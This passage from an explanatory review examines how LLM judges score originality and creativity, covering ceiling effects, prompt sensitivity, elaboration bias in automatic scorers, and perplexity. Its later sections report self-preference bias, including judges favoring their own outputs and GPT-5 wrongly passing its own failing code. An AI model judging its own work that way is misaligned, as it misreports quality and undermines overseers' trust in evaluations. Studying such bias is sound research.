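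The judge's scores on different dimensions correlated less with each other than the readers' scores did. Readers' creativity ratings correlated positively with all ten other dimensions, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise or usefulness. Taken alone, this could suggest that the judge separates the dimensions better than people do.

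The ceiling effect is a more likely explanation. The judge gave every AI story the same creativity score. The human stories averaged 4.90, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only about 0.4.

Novelty is a fairer test because the judge used more of the scale. Its novelty scores for the human stories had a standard deviation of about 1.1, but they showed no clear agreement with readers. They correlated more strongly with flexibility, which the rubric defined as variety of perspectives or themes, than with originality. So the judge scored novelty differently from originality, but there is little sign that its novelty scores measured what readers meant by novelty.

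The judge's scores on all 11 dimensions also fell as perplexity rose. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. So the stories the judge rated most original tended to be the most predictable to the underlying model. This may partly reflect a difference between the two sets, if the AI stories were both more predictable and more highly scored. Readers also gave slightly lower scores to less predictable stories, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. A negative correlation with perplexity is odd for an originality score, because the rubric defined originality as statistical rarity, but it does not prove that the score is wrong.

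These results come from one judge with one prompt. Llama 3.3 70B is older than most of the models whose stories it rated, and a stronger judge might use more of the scale.

### Asking for surprise instead of craft

Another way to test whether a judge can rate originality separately from quality is to have it judge the same texts by different criteria. A judge that can distinguish surprising ideas from well-made ones should pick different winners when the criteria change. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) includes a test of this kind with advertising ideas.

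Sixteen language models wrote three kinds of text for 100 brands: insights of under 10 words, campaign ideas of under 50 words, and "wild" ideas of the same length. In total, 678 people, most of them working in advertising and marketing, made 11,012 comparisons between pairs of responses. They chose the one they preferred without a rubric. Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then compared the same pairs under each of three system prompts:

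- The strategist prompt asked for ideas that were unique, unexpected and unforgettable.
- The surprise prompt asked only how original and unexpected the idea was.
- The craft-balanced prompt, adapted from a creative-writing benchmark, listed originality alongside writing quality, coherence and following instructions.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a response won only if the judge chose it both times. Bhat and colleagues turned the wins into a ranking of the 16 models and measured its Spearman correlation with the practitioners' ranking:

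| Task | Judge | Strategist | Surprise | Craft-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ideas | GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Ideas | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wild ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Wild ideas | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Wild ideas | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Insights | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
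| Insights | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Insights | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The judges' average correlation with the practitioners was 0.35 under the strategist prompt, 0.31 under the surprise prompt and 0.37 under the craft-balanced prompt, so asking for surprise did not improve their agreement. With only 16 models to rank, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, and only five of the 27 correlations did.

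Bhat and colleagues describe the rankings under the three prompts as broadly similar, with small shifts such as Llama 3.1 ranking higher on insights when the prompt asked for surprise. But they also write that changing the rubric's emphasis materially reorders the models. The second description fits GPT-4o's rankings for insights, which had a correlation of 0.22 with the practitioners' ranking under the surprise prompt and 0.52 under the craft-balanced one. The strategist and surprise prompts gave results more similar to each other.

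But those two prompts gave the judge much the same instructions. The strategist prompt listed "unexpected" among its three criteria and told the judge not to reward safe or predictable work. The same question also followed all three system prompts, asking which response "better answers the brief". A judge that gave more weight to that question than to the system prompt would produce similar rankings under all three, even if it could tell surprise from craft when asked directly.

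Rankings can also hide changes in individual verdicts, because each model's place depends on hundreds of comparisons and many of them could flip without moving it much. The models were close together in the practitioners' ranking, where the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. With gaps that small, chance affects the human ranking too, which limits how well any judge could match it.

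All three authors work for Springboards.ai, a company in the same market, so they may have a commercial interest in the paper's advice to leave final decisions to human experts. The data still support the claim that these judges ranked the models differently from practitioners, but are weaker evidence that the judges couldn't separate surprise from craft.

### Evidence that judges can separate the scores

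The results are more encouraging for the Alternate Uses Task. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested whether a language model produces more varied ideas when told to answer as different kinds of people. They first checked the model that would judge the ideas, Qwen3.6-27B, against human ratings of 139 valid answers that people had given in an earlier study. Two human raters scored each answer for originality, utility and surprise.

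The table shows two measures of agreement. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. The intraclass correlation also falls if the judge spreads its scores more or less widely than people do.

| Criterion | Judge and average human score, Spearman | Two humans, Spearman | Judge and average human score, intraclass | Two humans, intraclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
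| Utility | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Surprise | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The judge agreed with the two human raters most closely on originality by both measures, and its Spearman correlation there was close to the agreement between the two humans. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because its ratings were compared with the average of the two humans' ratings, which is less noisy than either rating alone. Its correlations with the individual raters were 0.55 and 0.60. Its advantage on originality over utility is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the intraclass correlations overlap (0.44 to 0.68 for originality and 0.28 to 0.53 for utility).

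These figures also limit how far the judge could have relied on a single impression. If its originality and utility scores always ranked the answers in the same order, that one ranking would have to correlate at 0.64 with human originality ratings and 0.60 with human utility ratings. This is possible only if the two sets of human ratings correlate with each other at about −0.23 or higher. Unusual answers in the Alternate Uses Task are often impractical, so the human correlation could well be lower than that, in which case the judge must have separated the two criteria to some extent.

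The judge's creativity and utility scores also moved in opposite directions when it rated new ideas. Moon and colleagues had another model, Gemma-4-31B, list uses for seven objects under different prompts. A plain request for alternative uses produced average scores of 2.72 for creativity and 4.30 for utility. With a prompt designed to bring out creativity and deliberately unusual personas, creativity rose to 3.39 and utility fell to 3.38. If the judge had scored both criteria on general merit, the scores would have moved in the same direction.

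Length and polish can't explain the change, because the prompts limited each use to five words and banned adjectives. But these scores are averages over many ideas, and they involve creativity, not originality. The judge also used different methods for the two scores. It ranked and scored ideas for creativity in batches that mixed the different prompts, but for utility it rated each idea on its own scale. The paper's "originality" measure is a distance calculated from numerical representations of the text, not a judge's score.

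Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five human annotators scored each text from 1 to 3 on six criteria. The table shows the Spearman correlation between judge and human scores, averaged over the seven judges:

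| Criterion | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

As with the object uses, the judges agreed with people most on originality. They agreed least on attractiveness, which covers the text's aesthetic appeal and is the closest of the six criteria to overall quality. The annotators' own originality and attractiveness scores correlated at 0.56, so people tended to find the more original texts more appealing.

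The judges' scores tracked human ratings much better for originality than for attractiveness, which suggests that the judges separate the two to some extent. If their originality score merely repeated their attractiveness score, the same score would have to track human originality much better than human attractiveness, which would be strange for a score meant to measure attractiveness. The result doesn't prove separation, because annotators may agree less about what is attractive, which would lower the correlation for any judge.

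Modarres and colleagues also tested how much the scores depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores when it answered the questions jointly correlated at 0.67 with its scores when it answered them separately. Rewording the question gave a correlation of 0.64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fluency scores were less stable, with correlations of 0.60 for joint scoring and 0.33 for rewording. Some of this is probably random variation between runs, and the two criteria had different judges. Still, a correlation of 0.67 means that joint scoring ranked many of the texts differently.

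Modarres and colleagues found in pilot tests that showing judges examples of texts with human scores generally lowered their agreement with people, whereas examples had helped in the engineering study. The best version, GPT-4.1 with a mixture of high-, medium- and low-scored examples, reached 0.34 for originality. Combining several judges by majority vote or letting them debate also made little difference, and the best result for originality was 0.42.

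A simple formula that multiplies a text's perplexity by its distance in meaning from the average text on the same topic did about as well. Its results correlated with human originality scores at 0.45 over all 200 texts. Perplexity was therefore useful here, although among stories it rose as judged originality fell. In a one-sentence text about love or longing, unusual wording may be most of what readers mean by originality. A story can also be original in its plot or premise, which perplexity captures less directly.

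### Are short ideas easier to score separately than stories?

Judges seem to agree with people more about the originality of short ideas than of longer texts. The correlations were 0.64 for object uses and 0.60 and 0.67 for engineering solutions without examples. For stories, Kendall's tau was below 0.31, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of less than about 0.5. But the average correlation was only 0.40 for the Persian texts, which are among the shortest. The studies also differ in their judges and in the reliability of their human ratings, so length may not be the cause.

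The engineering solutions had some of the highest agreement on originality, but their originality scores were the least separate from their other scores, so agreement does not establish separation. Advertising ideas are also short, and asking for surprise there changed little.

A second experiment by Bhat and colleagues allows a rough comparison between list-making and story tasks with the same judge. They gave the same 16 models 20 list-making tasks, such as naming uses for a bicycle inner tube, and 20 story prompts. GPT-4o scored each response for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration in one call. The correlation between originality and elaboration, calculated from the published averages for the 16 models, is 0.71 for the lists and 0.76 for the stories. The difference is small, and both correlations are partly due to some models writing answers that are both more original and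 more detailed.

Scores can also bunch together on lists of short ideas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge, seven of the 16 models received exactly 4 for originality on all 20 lists. Although these scores are below the maximum of 5, they don't distinguish between the seven models or between their lists.

How the criteria relate to each other may matter more than length. In the engineering study, every facet was part of originality, so a judge could score them all from one impression and still be roughly right. The same is true of stories if readers tend to find original ones better. In the object-uses task, originality and utility often conflict, so a judge can't score both accurately from one impression of merit. This task provides the strongest evidence that judges can separate originality from other criteria.

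A judge whose originality and utility scores move in opposite directions, as they did on average in Moon and colleagues' experiment, might still be using only one scale. It could place each proposed use of an object somewhere between ordinary and strange, then give the strange ones high originality and low utility, and the ordinary ones the reverse. Each score could then be predicted from the other. The most informative answers are both unusual and workable, such as grinding a brick into pigment for a mural, because they break this pattern. A judge that gives this use a low utility score just because it is strange has not rated the two criteria separately.

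## Length, detail and polish in originality scores

Moon and colleagues allowed a model five words for each new use it listed for an object, so the judge had little to score besides the idea. Most creativity tests set no such limit. One language model, asked for uses for a shoe, proposed a "Portable Zen Garden", described its fine sand, pebbles and toothpick rake, and ended with a promise of instant relaxation on the go.

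The bare name and the full answer propose the same use, so they should get similar originality scores. But the full answer gives a judge more to reward. The toothpick rake is arguably a small idea of its own. The sand and pebbles mostly explain how the garden works, and the closing line is advertising copy, which adds polish but no idea. If these additions raise the originality score, a developer can't tell whether a high-scoring answer contains a rarer idea or just a longer description.

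### Scorers trained on human ratings

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from two automatic scorers built for the Alternate Uses Task, OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) and CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring). Their developers further trained existing language models on answers that people had rated, to predict how people would rate new ones. OCSAI was originally trained on 27,217 rated answers, and CLAUS on 136,621 in 12 languages (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*).

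A prompted judge uses a rubric, which a developer can rewrite. OCSAI and CLAUS depend much more on patterns in their training data. If the people who rated that data tended to give detailed answers higher scores, both systems will probably do the same, even without instructions to reward detail.

These scorers do fairly well on answers written by people. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) compared them with GPT-4, which received a short definition of creativity and no rated examples. The test used about 50,000 German answers from 2,320 people across eight studies. Correlations with human creativity ratings were 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for CLAUS. OCSAI's website reports correlations of up to 0.81, but Saretzki and colleagues note that earlier results around 0.80 came from testing scorers on held-out parts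 of the same English data they had learned from.

Human raters disagree with each other too. In the five German studies with at least three raters, Saretzki and colleagues measured how closely each rater's scores followed the panel's combined scores. The average was 0.74 for human raters, 0.80 for OCSAI, 0.74 for GPT-4 and 0.66 for CLAUS. By this measure, OCSAI and GPT-4 were about as dependable as one trained rater. But a scorer that is accurate on people's answers may still misjudge a chatbot's, which are often longer and more detailed.

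### Cutting answers to the core idea

Domanti and colleagues tested this with 4,813 answers in Italian about uses for a shoe and a fork. Eighty-one psychology students had three minutes per object and gave 1,265 valid answers. ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions in 81 separate chats and gave 3,548. The students spoke their answers and an experimenter transcribed them, while ChatGPT wrote its answers, so the two sets were likely to differ in polish regardless of the ideas themselves.

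Two university students trained as raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for originality, without knowing who or what had produced it. They considered how uncommon, remote and clever each idea was. Their agreement was 0.93. OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o then scored the same answers, with GPT-4o following the human raters' instructions. Domanti and colleagues used each rater's scores separately to divide the student participants into a more creative and a less creative half.

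They then cut each answer to its core idea, such as "Portable Zen Garden", and had the three automatic raters score it again. The table gives average originality scores before and after the cut:

| Rater | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 1.99, not re-rated | 1.96, not re-rated | 2.11, not re-rated |
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.62 → 2.46 | 2.70 → 2.80 |
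| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 2.96 → 2.95 | 3.09 → 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 → 2.06 | 2.37 → 2.04 | 3.07 → 2.78 |

When scoring the full answers, the human raters ranked ChatGPT between the two groups of students, but all three automatic raters ranked it above both. When scoring only the core ideas, all three automatic raters ranked the more creative students first, although OCSAI's difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-4o's average score fell by 1.43 points for ChatGPT's answers but by only about 0.3 for the students' answers, so most of the drop was specific to ChatGPT's answers.

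The correlation between OCSAI's average scores and the human ratings also fell, from 0.59 for the students' answers alone to 0.28 when ChatGPT's answers were included.

Domanti and colleagues describe the automatic raters' preference for ChatGPT's full answers as self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or similar ones, higher than human raters do. But CLAUS also preferred ChatGPT's answers, and it runs on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model not closely related to ChatGPT. A general preference for detail explains this more easily, especially since the preference for ChatGPT's answers weakened or vanished when the detail was removed. A judge can still favor its own text for reasons unrelated to length.

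The reversal looks more complete than it is, because Domanti and colleagues divided the students into two groups but not the ChatGPT chats, so all of ChatGPT's answers are being compared with those of the better half of the students. Averaging the two student groups gives a rough comparison with all the students. On that comparison, cutting the answers reduced ChatGPT's lead from 0.21 to 0.14 points with OCSAI and from about 0.28 to zero with CLAUS. With GPT-4o, a lead of 0.77 became a deficit of 0.35. The description therefore accounted for all of the lead with CLAUS and GPT-4o, but only about a third of it with OCSAI.

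The human raters never scored the shortened answers, so the study can't show whether the new scores are more accurate. The full descriptions may have misled the automatic raters, since people read the same descriptions and still placed ChatGPT slightly below the students' average. But cutting an answer can remove something people would value. For example, "Portable Zen Garden" doesn't explain how a shoe could become one, and a judge may reasonably find the bare name less clever. GPT-4o's deficit of 0.35 could therefore be an overcorrection.

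The human ratings are also a coarse benchmark, because 94% of them were 2. The raters gave a score of 4 or more to 13 of the students' answers and six of ChatGPT's, though ChatGPT had produced nearly three times as many answers in total.

### Rewording answers instead of cutting them

Rewording an answer is less drastic than cutting it. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) took seven language models' answers to a modified Alternate Uses Task and made them less wordy while keeping the core ideas. They compared the original and reworded versions with answers from 30 people. They scored the answers with OCSAI, CLAUS and two older tools that measure semantic distance, or how far an answer's words are in meaning from the object in the question.

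The study reports differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Rewording reduced the models' advantage in originality from a median d of 1.46 to 0.80, or by about 45%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer scored higher than about 93% of human answers before rewording and about 79% after.

Rewording also made the models' answers look a little less alike. They still varied less than people's answers, but the gap fell from d = 0.85 to d = 0.57. Some of the apparent similarity among machine-generated ideas may therefore come from their style.

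Style explains a large part of the models' advantage here, but the rest is harder to interpret. The models may have had more original ideas, or the rewritten answers may have kept some features of machine-written text that raise the scores. Automated scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The medians also combine two kinds of tool, so they don't show how much the wording affected OCSAI or CLAUS in particular.

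### Does the machine advantage survive a control for length?

Two earlier studies of OCSAI seem to have opposite results. Min Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 202 university students in Germany to generate ideas with another student, Google or ChatGPT. The tasks included finding uses for pants and for a fork, and imagining a world without food. Human judges rated the student pairs' ideas the most original on all three, but OCSAI scored the ideas produced with ChatGPT higher, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*.

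The ChatGPT-assisted answers also tended to be longer. Tang and colleagues adjusted the scores for the number of characters in each answer, in effect comparing answers of equal length. Dolan reports that the ChatGPT advantage then disappeared, while Domanti and colleagues describe it as significantly reduced. Tang and colleagues attributed the original result to an elaboration bias, a tendency of OCSAI to overrate longer and more detailed answers.

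Vikram Arora and colleagues (2025) cut machine-written answers to their core ideas before giving them to OCSAI. According to Domanti and colleagues, OCSAI still rated ideas from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than those from human participants.

Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Tang and colleagues compared students using ChatGPT with pairs of students, the group human judges rated highest. Arora and colleagues compared answers written entirely by models with those of one undivided group of people. The choice of comparison group also changes the result in Domanti and colleagues' study. With OCSAI as the rater, ChatGPT's core ideas keep a small lead over those of the students as a whole, as in Arora and colleagues' study, but have no lead over those of the more creative half.

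The two controls also remove different things. Adjusting for character count treats a detail such as a toothpick rake the same as a slogan of equal length. It can also remove real differences in originality if the people with the best ideas write the most about them. Cutting a response to its core idea deletes the description but keeps the wording of what is left. For example, "Portable Zen Garden" still sounds like a product name, whereas a student speaking against the clock might say "fill it with sand and rake it".

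A machine advantage that survives such controls isn't necessarily a scoring error. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five people rated 4,541 ideas from teams of language models and 341 from human teams, without knowing the source of each idea. The ideas addressed six problems, such as plastic waste and employee turnover. The raters found the models' ideas much more novel than the human teams' ideas (d = 1.29) and about as useful (d = 0.08).

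So people can also find machine-generated ideas more novel, although wording may still affect their ratings when the source is hidden. In the shoe and fork study, by contrast, human raters scored ChatGPT-4o and the students almost equally. But the tasks differed, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues used teams of models that included OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

### Whether detail deserves credit

One could object that working out an idea is part of being creative, so a judge that rewards detail may be right to do so. Yu, Beaty and colleagues, in *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, make a version of this argument. Creative ideas often combine simpler ones, and a combination should be at least as creative as its most creative part:

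score(A) ≥ max( score(A1), score(A2) )

A is the whole answer, and A1 and A2 are its components. A longer answer is likely to contain more components, so Yu and colleagues expect it to score higher on average.

This is a good reason to give the toothpick rake some credit, but not the slogan, which adds no further idea. The formula also doesn't require the score to rise with every component. If the sand and pebbles are less original than the garden, adding them can leave the score unchanged. The argument can therefore justify some correlation between length and creativity across many answers, but not a higher originality score for the same idea expressed in more words.

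Psychologists measure detail separately from originality. Domanti and colleagues list four standard measures for tests like the Alternate Uses Task: fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the variety of categories), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality. OCSAI's website also offers elaboration scoring separately. A developer who values both originality and detail can score each one and choose how much it should count. If the originality score already includes detail, adding an elaboration score counts detail twice. Overall creativity scores can have the same problem. For the stories that Tutone and colleagues tested, the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores.

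In older semantic-distance tools, added length can also lower a score. Suppose someone suggests using a box as a "breakdance platform", and the distances from "box" are 0.9 for "breakdance" and 0.6 for "platform". A tool that averages them gives 0.75. If "sturdy" also has a distance of 0.6, adding it to the answer lowers the average to 0.70, although the idea hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which scores from averaging methods fell as answers got longer.

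Their own method uses only the most distant word, so both versions score 0.9. It matched human creativity ratings better than the competing semantic-distance methods in three datasets with 447 participants. But it has the opposite weakness, because an extra word can raise the score but never lower it. Adding one far-fetched word could therefore raise a dull use's score.

### How people respond to detail

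Human raters also tend to favor longer answers. Most of the studies Yu and colleagues review found that creativity ratings rose with elaboration, though at least one did not. Raters may be biased toward detail, or inventive people may explain their ideas more fully. The studies also collected ratings of creativity, to which detail is arguably more relevant than it is to originality alone.

People seem less easily swayed by length and polish when some of the answers come from a chatbot. Tang and colleagues' human judges preferred the student pairs' ideas even though the ChatGPT-assisted answers tended to be longer. Domanti and colleagues' raters gave ChatGPT's full answers about the same scores as the students' answers. But those raters had intensive training in what to look for, and untrained readers might respond more to polish.

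A direct test would have people and model judges rate several versions of the same idea. For the Zen garden, one version would give only the name, another would add the sand, pebbles and rake, and a third would add only the slogan. If the slogan raised a model judge's originality score but not people's, the judge would be rewarding polish. If the physical details raised both the judge's and people's scores, the judge's higher score for the full answer would be partly justified. Domanti and colleagues call for research on whether elaboration affects human raters in the same way.

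Human scores may also be less dependable for detailed answers. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, studied 10,449 answers from 387 elementary school students. Five trained judges rated originality with a high overall consistency of 0.844, but they disagreed more about the more elaborate answers. Dumas and colleagues point out that AI scorers learn from human ratings like these. If the same pattern holds for adults, the ratings used to train these scorers are least consistent for the long, detailed answers that chatbots often write.

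## Judges' taste for predictable and machine-written text

Cutting ChatGPT's answers to their core ideas shrank its lead with the automatic scorers but did not always remove it, so detail may not be the only feature of machine-written text that raises scores. Predictability may be another. Language models learn to write by predicting the next token, and a judge may give higher scores to text it can easily predict. Original writing is often harder to predict, so such a judge would tend to score it lower. Text from other language models would score higher, because they mostly choose words to which a language model assigns high probability.

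This explanation has three parts: judges favor predictable text more than people do, original text is less predictable than unoriginal text, and the preference affects originality scores as well as quality scores. Most of the evidence is only about the preference for predictable text and comes from judges choosing the better of two answers. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested did give lower originality scores to stories with higher perplexity, but this was only a correlation.

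### Unpredictable wording and original ideas

An original idea doesn't need unusual words. Here are two made-up answers to the brick task:

- "Grind it into powder and use it as paint."
- "Hem thy marrows about with ruddy, mortared oblongs."

The paint answer describes a rare use in ordinary words, while the marrow answer describes a garden wall in very strange ones. A language model would probably find the paint answer much easier to predict, so a judge that rewarded predictability would happen to favor the more original idea. If the wall were described plainly and the paint use strangely, the same judge would favor the less original idea.

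A story's original idea may take up only a few tokens. Suppose a 300-token story has an average surprise of 1.6 nats per token, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability. Its perplexity is exp(1.6), or about 5.0. Replacing one expected word with a very unexpected one might add 8 nats, but this would raise the average by only 0.03 nats and the perplexity to 5.1. Slightly unusual word choices throughout, adding 0.3 nats per token, would raise the perplexity to 6.7. A judge that prefers predictable text would therefore penalize an unusual style much more than a single unusual twist.

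### Self-preference and perplexity

The predictability account began as an explanation of self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Eight of the models that had written the answers also judged them. For each judge, Wataoka and colleagues calculated:

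bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. The difference between these rates gives it a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Two others had a clear bias, and the other five were near zero, three of them slightly negative.

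To find out why judges prefer their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge. They then compared how often people and judges chose each answer, which they could do for six open models. Four of the six preferred the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the models, this preference was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own. Since each judge's own answers were, on average, more predictable to it, they concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text.

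The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so this explanation remained untested on the judge with the most self-preference. One of the four models that strongly favored predictable answers, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, so favoring predictability doesn't always produce self-preference. But later Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to weak early models.

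In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed instead that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles, then compared their own summaries with the other models' and people's. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

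The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, and 500 articles were enough to raise accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose in line with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship, so it wasn't peculiar to recognition training. Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Recognition and low perplexity may also overlap as explanations, because low perplexity could help a model recognize its own text.

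When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each favored the summary labeled with its own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles. A label that only identifies the author as a language model doesn't seem to help. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini favored text labeled as human over text labeled as machine-written. On pairs of stories, swapping the labels shifted 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 22% of Gemini's. So if judges favor unlabeled machine-written stories, the cause is more likely to be something in the text than a general belief that machines write better.

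### How self-preference held up in later tests

A judge can choose its own bad answer without favoring itself. If it can't solve a math problem, it may not notice that its own solution is wrong, and another model's wrong solution might fool it just as easily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control.

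On news summaries like those in Panickssery and colleagues' study, self-preference reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. These results rest on only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior. Some self-preference remained elsewhere. On math problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by about 20 percentage points.

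This weakens the case for self-preference more than the case for a preference for machine-written text. The replacement answers also came from language models, so a judge that scored all machine-written text equally would show no self-preference in this test, even if it scored that text above human writing.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges preferred answers from related models and measured how much of this preference was associated with predictability. Judges from four families of open models compared answers in 9,312 trials, and no judge saw its own output. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Answers from a judge's own family were also easier for it to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families.

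When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. They describe the 61% as an association and don't claim that predictability causes that share of the effect. Text from a related model has many familiar features, including its formatting and its typical way of opening an answer, and perplexity may be a proxy for any of them.

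*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on objective criteria, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code in 38% of cases and unrelated models' failing code in 2%. Strong models tend to make subtler mistakes, which explains part of the gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was about 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code. Other judges showed little self-preference or the reverse. On medical answers, Llama 4 Maverick overrated its own work less often than that of unrelated models.

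Pombal and colleagues also tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges. They looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, where familiarity should make less difference. On code, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overrate their own work as others' work. The ratio was 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on simple instructions, which is not clearly different from 1. The ratio for code varied more with recognition, from 1.88 for code that judges identified as their own to 0.72 for code that they didn't.

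Predictability probably contributes to self-preference without fully explaining it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about judges' preference for answers in English. One judge's choices correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity, and it still favored English over Chinese when the answers were equally predictable. The effect of model size on self-preference is also unclear. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues' controlled results suggest that larger models show more.

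### Following two models through training

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training. This makes its writing more uniform. If the training also made models prefer uniform writing when they act as judges, they might give no credit to a model that learned to write more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for this preference in two open model families with 7 billion parameters each, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both have public versions from several stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

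Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable the stories were by calculating their average surprise per token under the base model of the other family. They included the prompt because a short text otherwise gives the model little context for its predictions, which makes the text look unpredictable. One OLMo-2 story, the single word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats without the prompt.

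Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers didn't ask for a written verdict, which a base model might not manage. They read off the probability that the model would name each story as the better one, averaged over both orders, and fitted this equation:

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability that the judge chooses the first story in a pair. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed. If training increased the judge's taste for predictable writing, b would become more negative.

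| Model | Surprise of its stories (nats, or change from base) | b when judging which story is "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story as "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
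| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Training made the models' writing clearly more predictable. The perplexity of Zephyr's writing, for example, fell from 8.2 for the base model to 4.9 after SFT. But training hardly changed how the judges responded to predictability. The two stories in an average pair for OLMo-2's judges differed by 0.40 nats of surprise. At that difference, the final judge favored the more predictable story by about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the base judge. Zephyr's judges slightly favored the less predictable story.

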